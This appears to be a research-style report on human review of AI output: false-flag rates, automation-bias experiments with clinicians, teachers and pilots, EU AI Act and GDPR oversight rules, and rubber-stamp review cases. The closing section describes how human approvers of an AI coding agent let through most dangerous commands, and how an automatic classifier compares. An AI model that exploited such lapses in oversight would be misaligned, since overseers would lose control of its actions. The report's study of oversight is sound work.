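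It is hard for a reviewer to keep opening flags that are usually false. The chance that the next 20 flags are all false is about 18%. Someone who handles 300 outputs in an eight-hour shift would get about 32 flags, or fewer than one every ten minutes. That rate is not an alarm flood and meets even EEMUA's goal, so checking the number of flags against a limit would not reveal the problem.

The share of real flags also falls as the AI improves, even if the flagging tool stays the same:

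| AI error rate | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 19 | 9 | 48% |

Computer security teams have dealt with large numbers of false alarms for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to a real attack.

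A 10% false alarm rate may also be optimistic when the flagging tool is an AI model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models used as checkers wrongly flagged 39% of correct items when they saw no record of how the work was done, and 60% when they saw a detailed record. They missed almost no errors. But half of the items in that test were flawed. If only 1% were, a 39% false alarm rate would produce about 396 flags per 1,000 outputs, and only about 10 of those flags would mark real errors.

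Other tests seem to give much better figures, but they may measure something else. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that for most AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of flags on clean copies of scientific papers were clearly false. This figure is a share of the flags, not of the correct items, and many of the flags raised general issues, which are rarely wrong. A more structured prompt cut one model's false flags from 12 to 9, but it also cut total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Buyers of a flagging tool would need to know which share the seller means and how common errors were in the test.

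### What false alarms do to people

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether people keep the two responses separate. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before each image a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was there. For some students, the researchers varied how often the red cues were right, and for others, how often the green cues were right.

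Wrong red cues (false alarms) affected students' trust in the green cues, but wrong green cues (misses) did not affect how far students followed the red ones. When 25% of the red cues were wrong, students ignored the green cues entirely, even though 90% of the green cues were right. So people who get too many false alarms may stop believing the tool when it gives the all-clear.

This distrust could help a reviewer. Someone who doesn't take a missing flag as proof that an output is correct will keep checking unflagged outputs, and may find an error the tool missed. But it also means extra work and, often, worse decisions. In every condition, the students with cues did worse than they would have done by always following them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports the same result for most studies of alarm systems, which matches the evidence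 that people overrule reliable machines too often.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that false alarms can do less harm than misses. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert that produced as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had one that produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group kept the cursor closer to the target and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. However, they responded about a second slower in some conditions, which fits the "cry-wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond less.

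The two experiments support different conclusions partly because Wickens and Colcombe reduced misses while they increased false alarms, as usually happens when a designer makes an alert more sensitive. About 70% of the alerts in the second group were real, compared with 8% in the worked example. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where dangerous events are very rare.

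Driving research is mixed too. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed something.

*Veritas-RPM* (2026) reports that often more than 70% of patient monitoring alerts need no action, and cites studies linking high volumes of alarms to slower responses, more overrides and less trust, a pattern known as alarm fatigue. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, and false alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems.

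Careful clinicians can have high override rates, as can clinicians who have stopped thinking. If 95% of alerts are false, a perfect clinician would override 95% of them, and so might one who overrides almost everything without reading it. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* uses override rates as a rough measure of false alerts, which assumes that clinicians are mostly right to override. To tell a careful clinician from a fatigued one, a hospital would need to know how often each overrides real alerts.

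### Grading, ranking and hiding flags

If most flags are false, a designer could show how likely each one is to be real. This is technically possible, since the strongest alerts in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* were true 66% of the time in historical patient data and the weaker ones 25%. Whether people use the extra information well is less clear. Wickens and Colcombe gave their pilots a middle category, "maybe", and found no general benefit over a simple on-off alert. In the first group, it made control of the cursor slightly worse. They cite two earlier experiments in which graded alerts did help, one of them only when the other task was hard. AI confidence displays resemble graded alarms, but someone reading a document may be less burdened than a pilot by taking a moment to interpret a color.

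The evidence for ranking alarms by priority is slightly better. When students faced 20 alarms in ten minutes, grouping the alarms by priority instead of by time improved their performance by about 40%, according to Automation World. With professional operators, Buddaraju found no significant difference. One possible reason is that only 5% of the professionals' alarms were high priority, compared with a third of the students'. Both groups gained time for urgent alarms by neglecting minor ones. For AI flags, ranking works only if the tool correctly identifies serious errors. If it classifies a misplaced decimal point as a formatting problem, the error will go to the bottom of the list.

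Hiding alarms works best when engineers know why they occur. At the ethylene plant, a stopped compressor caused most of the 250 alarms, so the system could safely hide them. The same is sometimes true in AI review. If one outdated exchange rate has caused errors in 200 invoices, the reviewer needs only one flag. This is an inference from control rooms, though a fairly safe one.

Hiding flags by raising the tool's threshold is riskier, because it also hides some real ones. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 1% of correct outputs but also only 60% of wrong ones. In the worked example, the total number of flags falls from 108 to 16, and the number of real ones falls from nine to six. A reviewer who opens every flag would see more errors with the original setting. But a reviewer who is so tired of false flags that they open fewer than two-thirds of the original 108, without being able to tell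 which are real, would see more errors with the stricter setting if they opened all 16. A designer therefore can't choose the best threshold without knowing how reviewers respond to flags.

Ignoring an approval request from an AI agent is safer than ignoring an alarm, because the agent does nothing while it waits, whereas the problem behind an alarm can get worse. But a busy reviewer can clear a request fastest by clicking "approve". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, a system that asks more often can be less safe, but this result is a calculation, not an experiment on people.

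### Tests with people who review AI

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* directly tested flags in a review task. People searched medical images for masses while software marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer masses that lay inside a mark, but incorrect marks led them to report more masses that weren't there. They also relied too heavily on the marks to find masses elsewhere. Similarly, in the air traffic experiment by Bowden and colleagues, highlighting hurt participants' performance when it failed to point at a conflict. These results from two quite different tasks support the worry that flags draw attention away from whatever they don't cover.

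When face recognition software flags two photographs as showing the same person, a human reviewer has to reject the false matches. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained people could remove many of them. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people caught a smaller share of those that remained, presumably because only the close lookalikes were left. Reviewers also did much better with some algorithms than with others that were equally accurate.

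Researchers have tested much less how reviewers respond after months of real work, when they have seen thousands of AI flags and most were false alarms. Evidence from hospitals suggests that many people stop responding, but someone reviewing documents alone can dismiss warnings more easily than a nurse can, clearing a whole list of flags in seconds.

An organization can catch some of the errors its AI fails to flag by also reviewing some unflagged outputs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance program. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When the AI's detection rate was lowered to 60%, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors, while combining this with ordinary review brought 25. Even when the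 AI flagged every detectable error, the combination brought 27 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 21 for reviewing flagged cases alone. These results depend on the assumed rates, and the simulation does not account for reviewers tiring of false flags.

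## How often do professionals follow wrong advice from AI?

Much of the evidence so far comes from studies of students, or of machines that were not AI. An experienced doctor may treat advice from an AI differently, and researchers can test this by giving professionals advice they already know to be right or wrong. In two recent experiments like this, professionals who had the right answer dropped it for the AI's wrong one in 14% of cases in one and 54% in the other.

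Two older experiments used mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) looked at cancers left unmarked by software that marks suspicious areas. Readers found 46% of these cancers without the software and 21% with it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

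The larger apparent harm in the second experiment can't be compared directly with the first, because the two measured different things. Alberdi and colleagues compared a faulty aid with no aid, so the whole 25-point drop is harm from the aid. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so their gap also includes the benefit of right suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Several newer experiments also have no unaided group, so the harm may be smaller than their results suggest.

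### Clinicians reading a model's recommendations

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

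The physicians who got flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the average by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

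Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of that loss may reflect help the physicians didn't get rather than harm from the errors. An earlier trial suggests that the missing help was small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The groups scored 76% and 74%, which is not a reliable difference. But the two trials used different cases, and physicians may get less help from access to a chatbot than from a finished recommendation.

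The trial by Qazi and colleagues also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem. (A related trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an extra safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

Nurses and physicians made similar mistakes in an experiment that gave them more reason to be suspicious. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 written cases. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points. They still accepted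 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Many of them seem to have sensed that something was wrong and accepted the advice anyway, but the lower average could also come from the people who rejected it. Choudhury and colleagues did not intend to test whether nurses can diagnose patients, and a nurse who can't judge a diagnosis has little basis for rejecting one.

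### Doctors who saw the results

Someone who follows wrong advice might learn from the consequences. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then found out whether the patient recovered.

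The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

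Following the labels may have made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, the doctor would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. This could also happen in a hospital that gives more care to patients an AI labels as promising.

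In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, regardless of their label. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. Because of this difference in treatment, a typical doctor would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and only about eight in the second. Seeing many treated patients recover makes it easy to credit the drug, especially if few patients go untreated for comparison.

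It isn't clear how much of this has to do with AI. The doctors may have trusted the labels whatever their source, and the experiments had no group that received the same labels from elsewhere. Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern in members of the public, and one of the changes they made for the doctors was to describe the labels explicitly as AI-based. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

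Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and medical training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defense of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which each doctor gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Eardrums and skin lesions

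Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance in the same experiment by having people answer first on their own and then again with AI. Two recent experiments with this design had very different results.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that was right about 18 and wrong about three.

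Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice, it fell from 41% to 25%. There were 322 instances in which a participant had been right and the AI was wrong, and in 174 of them (54%) the participant switched to a wrong answer. When the participant had been wrong and the AI was right, the participant switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 instances, or about half. (This second figure is approximate, because the published counts imply a final accuracy of 70% rather than 75%.)

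In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's advice had little influence on dermatologists. The 223 participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They then saw the AI's rating of each image and could change their own. The AI was wrong on five of the images, and the researchers had told participants that it was 80% accurate.

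The dermatologists gave up their answer in only 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. But they also took the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

These dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice 1,245 times, 15 times as often as they changed a right answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice. An organization that measured only over-reliance would still consider them excellent reviewers.

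The scoring slightly understates how much the dermatologists responded to the AI. An answer for a malignant lesion counted as right only above 60 on the 100-point scale, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 had responded to the AI but still got the case wrong. Even so, their reliance was low. On average, they moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position.

Other dermatologists have been easier to sway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020), 12 dermatologists classified 1,200 images with and without help from a working neural network. When they had been right and the network was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time on average, though with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%. The network also helped them more, raising their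 accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%.

The Swedish and German results may differ because the experiments collected second answers differently, though neither experiment tested this. The German dermatologists saw the AI's advice beside the answer they had just given, so accepting the advice meant visibly correcting themselves. The Swedish participants went through all the photographs before seeing any advice and may have forgotten their first answers.

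### Professionals who would have done better to copy the AI

Both experiments fit the pattern In-Mind reported, in which people using AI perform at a level between people alone and the AI alone. The trial by Goh and colleagues also fits, though its percentages are scores for diagnostic reasoning rather than shares of right answers.

| Experiment | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
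| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 64% | 75% | 86% |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Wider reviews have found similar results. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported pooled findings that when an AI is better than people at a task, having a person double-check it makes the results significantly worse than using the AI alone. It also cited a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI by itself.

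In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was, and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI. This explanation fits the German dermatologists well. They knew the AI was 80% accurate and were right 64% of the time themselves, but they barely changed their diagnoses.

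Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. So the same group can check less because an AI is there and still give its answer too little weight. This combination is especially bad because they are defending an opinion they put less work into.

One exception is a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks, which found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). The comparison with AI alone is also somewhat artificial, because a model that scores 92% on a written case has been given a neat summary of the patient, which somebody in a clinic would first have to produce.

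### The same grade from a colleague and from an AI

Most of these experiments can't show whether professionals defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed one student exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some exercises had four right answers and deserved an 8, while others had one and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

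When the existing grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the existing one, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for factors such as the teachers' subject and region, the distance from the fair grade was 22% larger with the AI label. When the existing grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

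These teachers were more willing to let a harsh mistake stand when it came from an AI, but the label mattered much less than having an existing grade to start from. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. With a colleague's grade, nearly half of that three-point error remained on average, and the AI label added about another tenth. Some of the remaining error may reflect teachers who would not grade strictly by counting right answers.

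Because the evidence against the grade was on the page, the result looks more like deference than a failure to check, although teachers filling in a survey for a €0.50 charity donation may not have read the list carefully.

The reason harshness mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more capable. But they report that teachers rated human graders as more capable than AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Nobody seems to have tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, but if it does, it could matter for decisions about loans or benefits, where a harsh mistake harms the applicant.

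### High error rates and invented systems

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than users would accept from a product in daily use. The share of wrong advice was 14% in the eardrum experiment, 21% for the German dermatologists, 30% in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 50% for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed recommendations, and 52% for the nurses.

High error rates exaggerate the total harm. If wrong advice costs 28 points on the cases where it occurs, physicians lose 14 points on average when half the cases are affected, but only 1.4 points when one in 20 is. Let g be the accuracy people gain when the advice is right, l the accuracy they lose when it is wrong, and e the share of advice that is wrong. AI advice then improves decisions when:

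e < g / (g + l)

In the eardrum experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so the AI would have helped as long as it was wrong less than half the time. For the German dermatologists, the gain was three points and the loss seven, so the AI would have helped only if it was wrong less than 30% of the time. The dermatologists resisted wrong advice better, but they needed a more accurate AI to benefit because they gained so little from right advice.

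But reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so these experiments may underestimate how likely reviewers are to follow any one piece of wrong advice in real work. The nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues rejected 50% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice, which corresponds to a sensitivity of just under 1 on the scale used earlier for rare errors. A reviewer who rejected a sixth of an accurate system's output would be hard to work with for long. If the same people rejected only 2% of right advice, with the same sensitivity, they would catch about 14% of the wrong advice.

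Researchers also have to choose which errors to include. Küper and colleagues chose theirs at random, regardless of how difficult the images were. The three eardrums with wrong advice turned out to be hard. On their own, participants were right about them only 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the rest. A real AI may fail mostly on cases that people also find difficult, where reviewers' own judgment would be less reliable. It may also make bizarre errors that anyone would notice. The physicians in Pakistan saw errors designed so that a trained doctor could identify them, but a doctor may not be able to identify the mistakes a language model makes naturally.

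The sessions were short and had low stakes. Each Greek teacher graded one exercise, and the dermatologists reviewed their 24 images without pay. Participants didn't have months to grow complacent or learn where the AI tends to fail. A doctor with a real patient might check more carefully, or might prefer to have the AI's agreement on record in case something goes wrong. Vinas et al. and Choudhury et al. also relied largely on participants to report truthfully that they were clinicians.

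Trials with real patients avoid many of these problems. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. The software must have been wrong about some women, and the readers may well have followed it in some of those cases, but they still found more cancers overall. The trial can't show how much better they would have done if they had caught more of the software's mistakes.

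### What experience protects against

When the AI is wrong, experienced professionals usually get more cases right than people with less experience. In the eardrum experiment, doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work were right on 36% of the photographs with wrong advice, compared with 17% for medical students.

Most of that advantage existed before the AI gave any advice, when the experienced doctors were right 56% of the time on those photographs and the students 35%. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18. Hedman and colleagues' figures also imply that the most experienced doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis about 47% of the time, and doctors with five years or less about 55% of the time. Experience seems to have made doctors much better at diagnosing ear conditions but only slightly better at sticking to a correct diagnosis.

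The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience gives stronger protection against wrong advice. The most and least experienced radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were incorrect, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still wrong more than half the time. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the most experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad suggestions or just more likely to know the answer.

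Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports an even larger difference among clinicians who read children's records and judged whether each child had autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. But judging from the published percentages, these results rest on only ten decisions, six by trained clinicians and four by trainees. The trained clinicians also did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones (56%), which is a good sign that chance played a large part.

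Experienced professionals can be too reluctant to follow AI advice when it is right. The more experienced German dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, yet their accuracy without it was only slightly higher, at 64.1% for those with more than five years of experience and 63.5% for those with less. Both groups gained about one percentage point from the AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem outside medicine, when people used AI to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. Experienced tutors often overrode correct AI advice, while people with no tutoring experience followed it and improved more. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts tend to distrust algorithms the most.

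Familiarity with technology may not protect people from following wrong AI advice. The Greek teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh grade were younger, had higher degrees or described themselves as good with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that both professional expertise and knowledge of AI affect over-reliance. They consider less experienced professionals who know little about AI especially likely to be misled by its explanations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Greek result, because people who feel confident with technology may not know much about how AI fails. The review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't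 show how common under-reliance is.

Resisting an AI's advice is useful only if the expert is usually right when the two disagree. Among the German dermatologists, when only one side was right, it was the AI 71% of the time. The dermatologists would have needed to recognize the other 29% of these cases, where they were right, and there is little sign in their answers that they could.

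## What happens when human review of AI becomes a routine requirement?

Participants in an experiment review AI advice for an hour or two and know that a researcher will look at their answers. Employees in a benefits office or a software company may review it for years because a law or company policy requires them to, possibly without anyone checking closely how they do it. The evidence from such workplaces is patchier, and some of it comes from companies with products to sell, but it reflects the effects of quotas, supervisors and repetition, which experiments mostly leave out.

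### The AI Act's duty of awareness

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in some regulated products and in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and disregard or reverse that output.

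These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start with the sensitive areas in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a private company bought in 2026 might therefore never have to comply. The regulation also softened organizations' duty to train staff, from ensuring that they understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

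One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The AI Act's duty to make human overseers aware of automation bias is weak even as written. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that this duty falls on the system's provider, while the bias arises in the organization that uses the system. That organization must appoint competent overseers, and it decides how many cases each reviewer gets and whether managers complain when reviewers override the system.

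Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the duty hard to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for a job application there may be no clear answer. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on the bias and hold both the provider and the user accountable.

Awareness probably doesn't protect people much. The students in the space-capsule experiment knew that the aid could be wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on language models, yet many in both groups seem to have followed wrong advice. Article 14 also has a general rule requiring effective oversight, which a provider would arguably break if its interface hid the evidence, even if every page warned about automation bias.

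### When a person only signs off

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorized by law.

The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organizations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a bank can't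 necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

Article 22 could still change because the EU is revising the GDPR. In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop proposed changes to the article's structure. The Council settled its negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and negotiations on the final text come next.

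The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why having a person involved may not help. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes assumptions that organizations make about human oversight, including these:

| Assumption | Why it can fail | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary more | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
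| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not recognize them as unusual | A British symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| The person deciding is not influenced by the system | A recommendation steers the decision | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| The person has the power to overrule the system | They may lack authority or fear the consequences | Advisers could not alter the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
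| People and machines make up for each other's weaknesses | They may add to them | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override its automation |

The exam advisers clearly lacked power, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Durham case is less clear, because officers who often followed the tool may often have had good reasons to agree with it.

The EDPS recommends that organizations treat an AI system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is useful for planning because a hospital or bank that works out how much harm its AI would do without a reviewer knows how much it depends on that reviewer.

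### Thousands of cases

Few organizations publish how long their reviewers take or how often they disagree with the machine. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

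The program was much simpler than a modern AI system, but the doctors had the same job as many AI reviewers. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a warning about automation bias would not have helped them, just as it would not have helped the analysts who used Lavender. The figures don't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

From 2014, software in Poland's job centers sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks met these people and could change their category, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Panoptykon attributed this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. These could discourage changes whether or not the software was right, although accurate software would also produce few changes. Poland's Constitutional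 Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government later abandoned the scheme.

Some reviewers have used AI to do their reviews for them. OpenAI pays contractors to grade its models' answers to real users. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several of these contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune blames the volume of work, though a wish to finish early could also explain it. An organization that only counted completed reviews would not have noticed the difference.

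Routine review has also caught serious errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that the workers were less likely to follow the software when the score it displayed was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

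These workers knew more about each case than the Cigna doctors could have. They had the caller's allegations and could look up records about the family, so they had more than the score to go on. The fault also affected the data used to calculate the score, and someone who can see the original records has a good chance of noticing that kind of error. The workers still followed some wrong scores, and because the study observed ordinary work, other differences between the cases could explain part of the result. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can use their own judgment in a job they do every day.

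### AI agents that ask for permission

The hotline workers made one decision per report, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to make dozens an hour, because the agent works in many small steps and can ask for approval at each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

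Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor summarizing Anthropic's results, reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

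The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had just started. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, or they may not have understood what the commands would do. Breaks wouldn't help with the second problem, because a harmful command can look much like a harmless one even to a rested reviewer.

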